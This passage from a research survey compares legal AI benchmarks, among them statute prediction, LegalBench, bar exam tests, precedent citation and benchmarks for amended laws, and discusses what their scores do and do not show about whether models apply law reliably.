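Models could often predict the outcome of a case even when they cited statutes poorly. In civil cases, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.232 on statutes and 0.782 on whether the court upheld, partly upheld or rejected the claims. Gemini 3 Pro's statute score was more than twice as high, but its outcome score was only slightly better, at 0.828. This suggests that a model can reach the court's result without being able to name the rules that support it, as with the bar exam answers that were right without citing the governing provision.

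### Which step is weakest

In both JurisBench and ChJGBench, models score lower on naming articles than on identifying disputed issues. This holds for all ten models on JurisBench's simple cases and for all nine models on every type of case in ChJGBench. Part of the gap comes from the grading, since an issue that is close in meaning can earn partial credit, while an article number is either right or wrong. The gap would probably shrink if the benchmarks gave credit for stating the correct rule without its number.

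LEGIT can't confirm this result because it doesn't score citations. The main weakness it found in models was in deciding issues, where GPT-4.1 covered 71% of the issues but got only 52% right. The issue scores in JurisBench and ChJGBench measure only whether a model identified the right issues, so high scores there are compatible with LEGIT's finding that models often decide issues wrongly.

Naming articles is not always the weakest step. In ChJGBench, the average score was 0.62 for statutes, but 0.51 for the amount of a criminal fine and only 0.30 for payments in administrative cases. The order of difficulty also depends on training. *JPO* (2026) trained a model on the successive stages of criminal judgment prediction, and the model reached an F1 of 0.94 on articles and 0.93 on charges, but only 0.55 on sentences.

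## How these tasks compare with other legal benchmarks

In statute prediction, a model receives the facts of a case and must identify the statutes that apply, while in dispute extraction it receives both sides' claims and must identify the issues in dispute. Other legal benchmarks give the model different parts of the problem, so their scores measure different abilities even when they cover the same area of law. The freezer case could be adapted for any of the tests below.

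| Kind of test | What the model gets | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Statute prediction | The facts | The product liability provision |
| Dispute extraction | The buyer's claim and the seller's defence | The issues: defect, causation, fault, liability |
| Multiple-choice exam | The facts, a question and four options | The right option |
| Essay exam | The facts and a question | Rules, application and conclusion |
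| Application with the law supplied | The facts, a question and the text of the law | Whether the seller must pay, or how much |
| Precedent citation | A legal question | The earlier judgments a court relied on |
| Drafting judicial analysis | The facts, the issue and a side to argue | Authorities and a full argument |
| Client consultation | The buyer's incomplete account | Questions about the missing facts, then advice |

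In JurisBench, Gemini 3 Pro was about twice as good at naming the legal type of a claim when it could choose from a list. A high score on a test with answer options is therefore weak evidence that a model could find the same rule without them.

### LegalBench

Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023), in *LegalBench*, assembled 162 tasks from 36 sources. Some came from existing datasets, and legal professionals wrote the others. The tasks cover six kinds of reasoning:

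- Issue-spotting: deciding whether an account raises a question in some area, such as housing law.
- Rule recall: stating a rule, such as the one on hearsay in US federal courts.
- Rule application: explaining how a rule applies to some facts.
- Rule conclusion: giving the outcome under a stated rule.
- Interpretation: working out what a legal text means, such as a clause in a contract.
- Rhetorical understanding: recognising what kind of argument a judge is making.

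Guha and colleagues illustrate the first four with a company that sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. The issue is where the company has its principal place of business. The rule, from a Supreme Court decision, is that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct it. They work in California, so the answer is California. In a rule-conclusion task, the model only has to give that answer.

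Issue-spotting here is much coarser than dispute extraction, because a model can classify a story about a landlord as housing law without identifying what the landlord and tenant disagree about.

At least 86 of the 162 tasks concern contract clauses, according to the task list published by Hazy Research, the Stanford group that hosts the benchmark. Of these, 38 use commercial contracts, 34 use merger agreements and 14 use confidentiality agreements. If every task counts equally, a model's average score therefore depends mostly on how well it reads contracts, which the court-derived tasks barely test.

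Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard of 1 October 2026 with 88.56%. Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.05 points lower, and Gemini 4 Argon was third at 88.30%. The top 38 models all scored at least 84.07%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was only 2.5 points behind the leader.

The scores are now so close together that the benchmark is not much help in choosing between strong models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 are one point apart on the leaderboard (87.03% and 86.04%) but 13 points apart on statutes in ChJGBench's civil cases (0.595 and 0.465). The leaderboard may also measure little of a model's ability to apply rules, because Hazy Research provides a guide for grading those tasks by hand, and an automated leaderboard can't easily include them.

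### Examinations

TW-LegalBench has two parts taken from official Taiwanese examinations, in addition to the judgment task on which models cited few of the court's provisions. The larger of the two has 16,493 multiple-choice questions from 2020 to 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on it, with 81.0%. Chen and colleagues estimate that human candidates need roughly 70% to 80% to pass, though they inferred this from combined exam scores.

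One question that all 13 models got wrong shows how an exam can test the ability to apply the law. A widowed parent gives one son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the other 1.5 million for a new business, then dies leaving 3 million. How much does the first son inherit? Under Article 1173 of the Civil Code, the business money counts as an advance on the inheritance, but the study money doesn't. The amount to divide is therefore 4.5 million, and the first son gets 2.25 million. Eleven models answered 1.5 million, and the other two answered 0.75 million.

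The other part has 117 essay questions from the examinations for lawyers, judges and prosecutors. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were also among the models tested, graded each answer against the official marking points. GPT-5's answers were fully correct on 166 of 580 points, partly correct on 187 and wrong on 42. They omitted the other 185, more than four times as many as they got wrong.

Five models passed the threshold for lawyers, but none passed the one for judges and prosecutors. Qwen3 235B had the highest exam total, though it got only 115 points fully correct. This may be because the totals cover four of the five years and partly correct answers earn up to 70% of a point's value.

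Essays also separate models that score similarly on multiple choice. Qwen3 235B and GPT-4o scored within three percentage points of each other on the multiple-choice questions, but Qwen got more than twice as many essay points fully correct.

*LEXam* (2025) tests Swiss, EU and international law with both multiple-choice and open questions. The questions come from 340 law exams in 78 subject areas, and the open ones have long reference answers. An LLM judge, adjusted with experts' help, grades the responses. According to *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark of court work, LEXam found a significant gap between performance on multiple-choice questions and on free-form argument.

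### Tests that supply the law

A model may give a wrong answer because it hasn't learned the rule or because it misapplies a rule it has learned. Supplying the law makes the first cause much less likely.

SARA, the Statutory Reasoning Assessment, does this with US tax law. It dates from 2020 and later became part of LegalBench, according to *Solving versus Verifying* (2026). *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) explains that it uses nine sections of the tax code, edited to be self-contained and unambiguous. People also translated the sections and cases into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, so a program can work out each answer. The gold label therefore follows from the rules rather than from what a judge chose to cite.

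SARA has both numerical and yes-or-no questions. In the 96 numerical cases described in *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025), the model has to calculate the exact tax owed from facts such as income and filing status. *Imprompt* (2026) tested three models on 276 of the yes-or-no questions. By majority vote, the models got 52.9% right when asked directly with the text of the law, and 59.1% when a program took them through the rules step by step.

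Random guessing would get about half of these questions right. The sections depend on each other, so a single mistake about one definition can change the final answer. The result applies only to the three models in the study, and stronger ones may do much better, but it shows that most of the difficulty can remain even when the prompt includes the right text.

SARA removes ambiguity, which also removes the need to interpret the law. In court, the parties often disagree about what a rule means, and *Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark* (Oh, Hwang and On, 2026) keeps more of that difficulty. Each question comes with the precedents needed to answer it. The benchmark has 283 multiple-choice questions with 1,103 precedents, and 169 essay questions with 550 precedents and 2,739 grading points.

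Oh and colleagues tested more than 30 models and found that large gaps remain, especially on the essays. Reasoning models consistently beat general ones, but they had no clear advantage at classifying disputes in the study by Yu and colleagues. This may be because written-out reasoning helps more with applying a known rule than with guessing which category an annotator chose.

An LLM judge grades the essays. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, reports a correlation of 0.8 between the judge's scores and lawyers' scores, falling to 0.7 on hard items. The lawyers' scores correlated with each other at 0.93 on easy items.

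### Tests in which the authority is a precedent

A lawyer who relies on a precedent has to know whether later courts have overruled it, criticised it or distinguished it (found that it doesn't apply because the facts differ). *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether models can recognise this treatment in 239 pairs of American cases. The model reads how the later judgment discusses the earlier one and chooses a label for the treatment.

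Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with five broad labels (79.1%), and GPT-5 mini scored highest with 16 detailed labels (67.7%). These scores are less impressive given that a program could get 65% by always answering "limited or distinguished", which was acceptable for 156 of the 239 pairs.

Demir and Canbaz also measured how serious the mistakes were. They gave each broad label a severity $s$, from 1 for a neutral citation to 5 for an invalidated precedent, and averaged the distance between the predicted label $\hat{y}_i$ and the correct one $y_i$:

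$$\text{average severity error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| s(\hat{y}_i) - s(y_i) \right|$$

Mistaking an overruled case for a neutral citation adds 4 to the error score, while mistaking it for a criticised one adds only 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error score was 0.39. Statute prediction could use a similar scale, since naming the wrong paragraph of the right article is a much smaller mistake than naming an unrelated statute.

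*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) is the American counterpart of statute prediction, with 23,646 items drawn from 1,000 court opinions. In the hardest tasks, a model gets a legal question from an opinion and has to recall the precedents the court cited. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest F1 of 21 models, at 6.80 out of 100. When given some of the citations and asked for the rest, it scored 6.35.

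As with cited statutes, a precedent that the court didn't mention counts as wrong even if it supports the same point. Models could also write at most 400 tokens, which limited how many cases they could list. But these limits don't explain why the models so rarely admitted uncertainty. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of low-scoring answers on the recall and case-matching tasks named a specific authority. Telling three models not to guess made two of them decline much more often, but it didn't make their citations more accurate. Liao's experiment with Taiwanese bar questions had a similar result.

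Models did much better at checking a citation than at recalling one. They scored between 67 and 96 on deciding whether a cited case was the right authority and correcting it if necessary. I don't think these scores show that the models know the cases, because a DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 90.8 while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.4. The small model may have tended to give whichever verdict was usually correct.

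### Graded practical work

Several benchmarks test output closer to what lawyers and judges produce. *CourtReasoner* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2025) is based on 50 American court opinions. An AI agent with access to legal sources gets the facts, the issue and a side to argue, and writes the court's analysis. Lawyers and paralegals then give separate scores from 0 to 4 for the citations, the account of each rule's conditions and the argument.

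Han and colleagues report that more than 60% of outputs from leading models contained invalid arguments and more than 53% had irrelevant citations. These figures probably include any output with at least one such flaw, because the average ratings were fairly high. The next table shows the average ratings for GPT-4o Deep Research, the agent tested under the most conditions.

| Condition | Citations | Conditions of the rule | Argument |
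|---|---|---|---|
| Court's side, all facts | 3.33 | 2.96 | 3.08 |
| Most important fact removed | 3.00 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Second most important fact removed | 3.06 | 2.69 | 2.63 |
| Least important fact removed | 3.13 | 2.75 | 2.69 |
| Opposite side, all facts | 2.42 | 2.17 | 2.25 |

Removing a fact was meant to show whether the agent understood why the court ruled as it did. If it did, removing the most important fact should lower the argument ratings far more than removing the least important one, but the ratings are almost the same. The prompts for these conditions also told the agent not to reuse the court's method or cite the original case, and those instructions may have caused much of the drop.

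Arguing the opposite side lowered the ratings most. The study describes 50 outputs for this condition, but the published percentages are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests only 12 ratings went into the averages. *A Benchmark for Long-Horizon Reasoning with Dispute Resolution* also removes single facts, and grades legal research on ten criteria.

*PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of Chinese legal work, with 60 client consultations, 750 case analyses and 40 documents to draft. Legal experts wrote about 12,500 grading points for the 850 questions, spending an average of three hours on each question. The clients' accounts include emotional language, irrelevant details and legal mistakes.

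The grading points exposed omissions in one answer about a couple who divorced on paper but went on living together, and later disputed a lottery win. A grader working without the points gave the answer 76.5 out of 80. With them, it got 49 because it left out why the couple had divorced, skipped part of the analysis and missed a key provision.

GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score of 24 models, at 69.67%. Gemini 3 Pro graded the answers, and its scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the task. A common drafting failure was following the client's instructions too readily. Some models wrote a claim for a client who had no right to sue, or addressed it to the wrong court.

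*TriBench-Ko* looks at the risks of using models in court. It has 1,414 true-or-false items on four tasks: summarising judgments, finding precedents, extracting issues and analysing evidence. In an issue-extraction item, the model reads a legal text and decides whether a proposed issue is correct. Some false statements contain an invented fact or precedent, while others leave out something essential. Other items test whether irrelevant personal details, leading questions or repeated prompts affect the model's answers.

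GPT-5.4 did best of 13 models, with a macro-F1 of 0.835. It scored 0.933 on statements with invented content but 0.533 on those with omissions. Part of this gap may come from the question, because in the printed examples the model has to say whether a summary is accurate, and an incomplete summary can still be accurate. The test also differs from writing a list of issues, because a model could be poor at noticing gaps in someone else's list and still cover everything in its own.

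SG-LegalClarify, published on 12 November 2026, concerns facts that a user leaves out. Someone might ask about the penalty for speeding, for example, without giving their speed, type of vehicle or existing penalty points. Scale AI built the benchmark with a Singapore government agency, according to Sehwag (2026), *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*. Legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions, and 760 of them have two versions, one with essential facts missing and one complete, which makes 1,860 scenarios.

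Without web search, the best of 19 models met 69.8% of the mandatory grading criteria, and models asked no question in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts. They also asked unnecessary questions in about 28% of the scenarios with complete facts. LexPilot found the same two problems with Chinese civil cases, so they are probably not limited to one legal system or one simulated client.

Even when models with web search had asked about every missing fact, they reached the correct conclusion only 55.6% of the time. They reached a wrong conclusion 32.1% of the time and gave none in the remaining 12.3%.

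### The scores side by side

| Benchmark | Source of items | Gold label | Scoring | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChJGBench, civil statutes | Chinese judgments | Provisions the court cited | F1 | 0.595, Gemini 3 Pro |
| LexIssue | Chinese judgments | Issues written by lawyers | F1, LLM judge | 0.715, Gemini 3 Flash with retrieval |
| LegalBench | 36 legal datasets | Mostly fixed answers | Accuracy | 88.56%, Claude Fable 5 |
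| TW-LegalBench, multiple choice | Official exams | Official answers | Accuracy | 81.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| TW-LegalBench, essays | Official exams | Official marking points | Two LLM judges | 166 of 580 points fully correct, GPT-5 |
| LEXam | University law exams | Answer keys and reference answers | Accuracy, LLM judge | Lower on essays than on multiple choice |
| SARA, yes or no | Tax scenarios | Answers that follow from the rules | Accuracy | 59.1%, vote of three models |
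| Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark | Bar exam questions | Answer keys and grading points | Accuracy, LLM judge | Largest gaps on essays |
| Precedent treatment, broad labels | American judgments | Expert labels | Accuracy | 79.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| LegalCiteBench, recall | American judgments | Precedents the court cited | F1 | 6.8 out of 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| CourtReasoner, argument | American judgments | No single answer | Ratings by lawyers and paralegals | 3.08 out of 4, GPT-4o Deep Research |
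| PLawBench | Real cases and consultations | Experts' grading points | LLM judge | 69.67%, GPT-5.2 |
| TriBench-Ko | Korean judgments | Labels checked by three lawyers | Macro-F1 | 0.835, GPT-5.4 |
| SG-LegalClarify | Questions by lawyers | Experts' criteria | Three LLM judges | 77.8% with web search |

The scores are on different scales and the models date from 2024 to 2026, so the table can't show whether, for example, American precedents are harder to recall than Chinese statutes. It is fairer to compare whether the same models do well on different tests.

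### Whether the same models lead

A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The next table gives rank correlations calculated from the published scores of three studies, each of which tested one set of models on several tasks.

| Study | Tasks compared | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TW-LegalBench | Multiple choice and essays | 13 | 0.94 |
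| TW-LegalBench | Multiple choice and statute citations | 12 | 0.27 |
| Same, without two small Taiwanese models | Multiple choice and statute citations | 10 | 0.89 |
| PLawBench | Consultation and case analysis | 24 | 0.74 |
| PLawBench | Case analysis and drafting | 24 | 0.77 |
| PLawBench | Consultation and drafting | 24 | 0.81 |
| LegalCiteBench | Recalling citations and verifying cases | 21 | −0.22 |

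In the Taiwanese results, multiple-choice exam scores predicted citation scores well for ten of the twelve models. The exceptions were Llama-Taiwan 8B, which was second to last on multiple choice but cited statutes best, and Breeze 7B, which was last on multiple choice but tied for fourth on citations. Both were trained on Taiwanese text and may have memorised court judgments. A good citation score can therefore come from general ability or from familiarity with the local documents, and the score alone doesn't show which.

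Xu and colleagues found a related split in their Chinese tests. Doubao-1.5-Pro was the best at recall, but it did worse than models with weaker recall at working out which articles applied to a case.

PLawBench's correlations are fairly high partly because its 24 models include some very weak ones, which do badly on every task. The order near the top varies more from task to task. GPT-5 came second in consultation and drafting but twelfth in case analysis, and Qwen3-Max came third in consultation and case analysis but thirteenth in drafting.

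Six models appear in both LegalBench and LexPilot. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash take the top three places on both. The other three rank in the order Kimi K3, MiniMax-M3 and GLM-5.3 on LegalBench, and in the reverse order on LexPilot with complete facts. A general legal score can therefore help rule out a weak model, but someone choosing between strong ones needs a test close to the intended work.

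### What each kind of test misses

Dispute extraction tests whether a model can find where two opposing accounts conflict, which most of the other benchmarks don't test. Exam questions usually give one neutral account, CourtReasoner supplies the issue, and a client consultation has only one side. *TriBench-Ko* includes issue extraction, but the model only has to judge an issue that someone else has written, while LexIssue requires it to write the list of issues itself.

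Statute prediction can also cover far more areas of law for the same money. A program can copy citations from thousands of judgments on hundreds of kinds of dispute, while PLawBench's experts needed three hours per question and produced only 40 drafting tasks. That breadth makes it easier to find the areas in which a model is weak.

Court-derived tasks leave out most legal work that never reaches a judgment, such as reading contracts and advising someone not to sue. They rarely test whether a model can argue the losing side, notice that a client has left something out, or check that an authority is still valid. A model can also name the right provision without showing that it can apply it, whereas SARA and the inheritance question test application directly.

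JurisBench and ChJGBench, which took their gold labels from the court's citations, found that models were worse at naming provisions than at identifying issues. Models also do poorly at identifying the right law in benchmarks where lawyers wrote the grading points, so the weakness can't be only a side effect of taking labels from judgments. In PLawBench's case analyses, all 24 models scored lower on statutes than on facts, reasoning or conclusions. The best statute score was 53.61%, by Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 65.49% on reasoning. In SG-LegalClarify, models met only 56.5% of the criteria for recalling the correct rule, even with web search.

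## Whether a high score shows that a model can apply law reliably

Suppose a model scores 0.90 on statute prediction. This shows that the model can apply law reliably only if five other things are true:

1. The court's answer is right and complete.
2. The input doesn't hint at the answer.
3. The model reached the answer by applying the rule to the facts.
4. The model would do as well on new cases and after the law changes.
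5. The errors it still makes are tolerable in use.

The evidence on some of these points is thin, partly because most research on predicting judgments focuses on raising scores on standard datasets, as *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Feng, Li and Ng, 2026) points out.

### Courts that disagree

Appeals are the clearest sign that a court's answer may be wrong. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner in Türkiye. A lower court found the interference with the prisoner's rights unlawful. The Turkish Constitutional Court overturned that finding, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted the restriction as proportionate. A test item based on the lower court's judgment would have the opposite gold label to one based on either later judgment.

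*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) is a Thai benchmark built from 1,670 cases decided by three courts, including the Supreme Court. Of its 4,071 sub-questions, 511 concern points on which a court disagreed with the court below. Its cases were chosen for their difficulty, so that proportion doesn't show how often appeals succeed. But higher courts may since have reversed some of the first-instance judgments that LexPilot and LexIssue use.

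Judges on the same court also disagree. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 decisions in which two judges of a US federal appeals court outvoted a third. About 13,000 such decisions since 1950 met their criteria. GPT-4o agreed with the majority 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%; guessing would give 50%. These scores are weak evidence of the models' legal ability, because one of the three judges in every case also disagreed with the majority.

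Disagreement limits what a very high score can mean. Suppose a court gets 90% of yes-or-no cases right. A perfect model would then agree with the court 90% of the time. A model exactly as good as the court, but with independent errors, would agree with it

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$$

of the time. A model that agreed 95% of the time would have to repeat at least half of the court's mistakes. Nobody knows the real figure for any of the courts in these benchmarks, so it is unclear where their scores reach this limit.

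This is less of a problem for statute prediction than for judgment prediction, because judges who disagree about the result may still agree on the rule. In one of the American cases, the question was whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary. Some models upheld the restriction and others rejected it, but they all applied the same test. The provisions a court cites are therefore probably a more stable standard than its result, but predicting them correctly shows less about whether a model can apply them.

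### Hints in the input

Most inputs include facts that a judge wrote after deciding the case. These facts can hint at the answer, and researchers have no way to remove the hints completely. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), a study of benchmarks built from the court registries of six European legal systems, masked the names of the labels in the input and tested the models again. Masking left the documents' structure unchanged, so the models could still have used clues in it.

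However, a model may do poorly even with a lot of help. Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the facts as the European Court of Human Rights had stated them, the relevant national law and a list of the precedents the court had cited. The model had to predict whether the state had violated the right to freedom of expression. It was right in 77% to 82% of 22 recent cases, depending on the prompt, while answering "violation" every time would have been right in 77%.

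### Matching the court without applying the rule

Older classifiers sometimes reached high scores using clues that had no legal meaning. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* examined a dataset for predicting whether the court had found any violation. About 2,600 of its 7,000 training cases were labelled "no violation" even though the court had rejected them as inadmissible on formal grounds, without considering whether there was a violation.

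Almost all inadmissible cases began with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representative. In the other cases, this sentence was in a part of the judgment the dataset left out. The paragraph numbers in the inadmissible cases were also lower, because no section came before the facts. A classifier could therefore identify many "no violation" cases from the word "represented" or low paragraph numbers.

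The classifier did use these clues. Its macro-F1 fell from 81.2 to 51.2 when the researchers removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases. Adding the word "represented" to a case with a violation could also reverse the prediction. Two other clues were the length of the text and the country involved.

The researchers then trained new versions that made less use of these clues. To reduce the use of text length, for example, they added a second program that tried to guess the length from the classifier's internal representation of the case, and they trained the classifier to make that guess harder. The best version scored 81.5, almost the same as the original. They also compared the paragraphs that most influenced each version with those an expert had marked as relevant. The overlap was 29.7% for the original classifier and 34.5% for the best new version, compared with 28.2% for paragraphs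 chosen at random. A classifier can therefore keep its score without its known shortcuts while still relying mostly on text that a lawyer would not use.

A language model that hasn't trained on this dataset is unlikely to have learned that "represented" signals an inadmissible case, but it may have other biases. Raina and colleagues noticed, for example, that GPT-5.4 tended to predict violations. They also had three senior law students rate, from 1 to 5, how thoroughly the model carried out each step of the legal test. The average rating was 4.27 when the prediction was correct and 4.20 when it was wrong, and the correlation between rating and correctness was 0.08. This is only weak evidence that reasoning and accuracy are unrelated, because most ratings were 4 or 5 and the students' agreement beyond chance was very low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.09).

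The Thai benchmark provides better evidence that finding a rule and applying it are separate skills. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 33 models on 500 cases, giving them the statute sections the court had relied on so that they only had to apply the law. The proprietary models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers, and the open-weight models in 39% to 79%.

When the models had to search for the law themselves, citation accuracy was only loosely related to answer quality. Three LLM judges graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai Bar Council's official scale. Answers with a citation F1 of at least 0.75 scored 2.3 points higher on average than answers that cited none of the court's sections. But citations explained only 13% of the differences in score between answers from the same model. Liao's bar exam results also suggest a loose link, since right answers often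 came without the governing provision.

Changing the facts of a case is a more direct test of whether a model applies a rule. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) does this for statute prediction, using some changes that should alter the applicable statute and others that shouldn't. A model that applies the rule should change its answer only for the first group, while one that matches familiar words may change its answer for either group.

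### Judgments the model has already read

A model can also match the court by remembering the case. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), a model had to use only earlier information to predict a January 2018 ruling on an appeal over US social security benefits. The model recalled the ruling, so it gave the opposite result a probability of zero. When the researchers blocked later information, that probability rose to 0.15. This was an extreme case, and legal prediction had the least leakage of this kind on average among the tasks they studied.

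*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested whether models rely on recognising cases when they answer questions from CaseHOLD, an American benchmark. Each question gives a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, and the model chooses which of five statements describes what the earlier case decided. The researchers replaced all case names and citations with invented ones, removed the citation of the earlier case, or showed the model only that citation.

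| Model | Original | Invented names | Citation removed | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider v1.2 | 90.1% | 89.4% | 87.7% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 74.4% |
| d1-ultra | 86.2% | 84.0% | 83.3% | 63.1% |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.8% | 77.1% | 78.3% | 45.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.1% | 76.1% | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 73.8% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 41.7% |

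Guessing would give 20%, so the last column suggests that the models recognise many of the cases, although a case name can also hint at the subject. But using invented names lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 3.2 points, so the models' correct answers do not seem to depend on recognising the cases.

Another approach is to use cases decided after a model's training cutoff. *Multi-Legal-Bench* found no sign that models were more accurate on decisions they could have been trained on, but only two of its models had training cutoffs before all the 2025 decisions. *VERDICT* (2026) built a Chinese test set called CJO2025 from criminal cases decided after 1 January 2025. These cases are too recent to be in the training data of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5, but newer models may have been trained on them. Raina and colleagues used judgments published from April 2025 onward, but about half of these could have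 been in GPT-5.4's training data, which ran to the end of August.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues keep their 500 test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. A model may still have been trained on the court decisions the questions come from. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of 10 without being given any legal text, and the study can't show how much of that score comes from knowledge of Thai law and how much from memorised Thai cases. Chen and colleagues attribute the best citation score in the Taiwanese benchmark to memorised judgments.

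The evidence so far suggests that contamination usually adds a few points to scores and only occasionally determines an answer. It matters more when a model cites provisions from memory than when it chooses between written options, because the judgment contains the provision numbers.

### New cases and amended laws

A model's performance can decline even if the law stays the same, because the cases change. In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) trained four small language models on Ukrainian court decisions from one of three periods: 2008–2013, 2014–2021 or 2022–2026. Models trained on an earlier period lost up to 27.2 points when tested on later decisions. Large language models train on much more varied text, so they may lose less.

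Changes in the law are a more basic problem. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 Thai decisions and found that 50.7% cited law that had since changed. They also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Nine recorded which version of a statute the gold label relied on, but none graded models on using the right version.

One of their cases shows how this can mislead. An insured woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a payment from Thailand's Social Security Fund. The section then in force did not include siblings among the relatives who could inherit, so the court refused the claim in 2014. A 2015 amendment added siblings. A model that read the current text said the sister could inherit, which was wrong for this case, but it could still have cited the right section.

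To measure the effect, they gave 13 open-weight models either the version of each section that applied at the time or the current version.

| Change since the decision | Loss in answer score from reading the current text |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| Amended, wording only | 0.00 |
| Amended, rule changed | 0.45 |
| Repealed | 0.79 |

When the rule had changed, citation F1 fell by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the answer score fell by 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 10. Both average losses are modest, at about 4% to 5% of the scale. But the answer score fell mostly because the reasoning got worse, which citation F1 can't measure because it is based on section numbers.

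The test also uses old cases, so it can only show whether a model wrongly applies the new rule to them, while a lawyer with a current case worries that the model will apply the old rule. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law. They got 80% to 100% right on established topics, but only 50% to 70% on questions involving the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. Each topic had just ten questions, so the true gap may be much smaller or larger.

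### LawShift: rewriting the criminal law

*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models change their predictions when a Chinese criminal provision is revised. It divided each provision into six parts: who acts, what they do, what they do it to, the objective conditions, the mental conditions and the punishment. Its 31 types of revision widened or narrowed the scope, added or removed conditions, or changed the punishment.

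No court has applied these invented revisions, so there are no judgments to use as gold labels. Han and colleagues instead worked out how each revision should affect the prediction. Suppose a provision punishes theft only above a certain value, and a revision removes that condition. A person who stole something below that value should now be guilty, while the result for someone who stole a car shouldn't change. A model passes if it predicts the expected result for each case.

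The five models tested were reliable when a revision to a rule should leave the prediction unchanged, but did poorly when it should change the prediction. A model that ignored the revision would show the same pattern, so the first result is not evidence that the models understood the new rule. Large language models adapted better only when the revision changed the criminal sentence, perhaps because that usually means replacing one number with another. All five models also did worse when the same change was worded less directly, which suggests that they relied partly on matching keywords.

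*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026) uses a similar design for Chinese environmental law. A model receives the same facts with an original provision and an altered one, and has to decide whether the penalty changes. Tests like these are useful because a model can't pass them by remembering the real statute.

### CALRK-Bench: which version of the rule applies

*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tests three abilities that a lawyer needs before applying a rule under Korean law. Every question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

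The first task has 100 questions. In each, the model reads a summary of a judgment and a description of how the law later changed, then chooses when the act and the trial would have to take place for a court to reach the same conclusion. The old rule gives the right answer in half of the questions, and the new rule does in the other half. The reasoning setting controls how much a model works through the problem before it answers.

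| Model | Old rule applies | New rule applies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 72.0% | 82.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 49.3% | 76.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 42.7% | 74.7% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking version | 48.0% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 20.0% | 72.7% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.3% | 60.0% | 32.7% |
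| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 62.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, standard version | 6.0% | 56.0% | 31.0% |

Llama's average is a little better than guessing, but it got every question about the old rule wrong. It seems to have applied the new rule every time. More reasoning helped a lot, so this weakness may be smaller in current models. Of the 100 questions, 44 concern laws that the Constitutional Court struck down, 48 concern changes in precedent, and only eight involve an amended statute, so the task is weak evidence of how well models handle ordinary amendments.

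In the second task, the model gets a legal question and some statutory provisions, and must identify which other provision it needs, if any. GPT-5 with low reasoning was right 97.3% of the time when it had everything it needed, but only 65.1% when it had some of the provisions and needed another. With minimal reasoning it scored 71.7% on the questions with a missing provision, so more reasoning made it worse. Jung and colleagues suggest that the model fills in the missing provision from memory without identifying that it is missing. The 279 questions come from only 22 real consultations, so a few unusual consultations could strongly affect the scores.

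In the third task, the model reads about a change in how courts decide an issue and identifies whether it came from a shift in social attitudes, the text of the law, precedent or the factual background. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 70.7%, while GPT-5 with low reasoning scored 54.7%. GPT-5 tended to attribute the change to the factual background, while Gemini tended to attribute it to social attitudes.

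### Asking the same question twice

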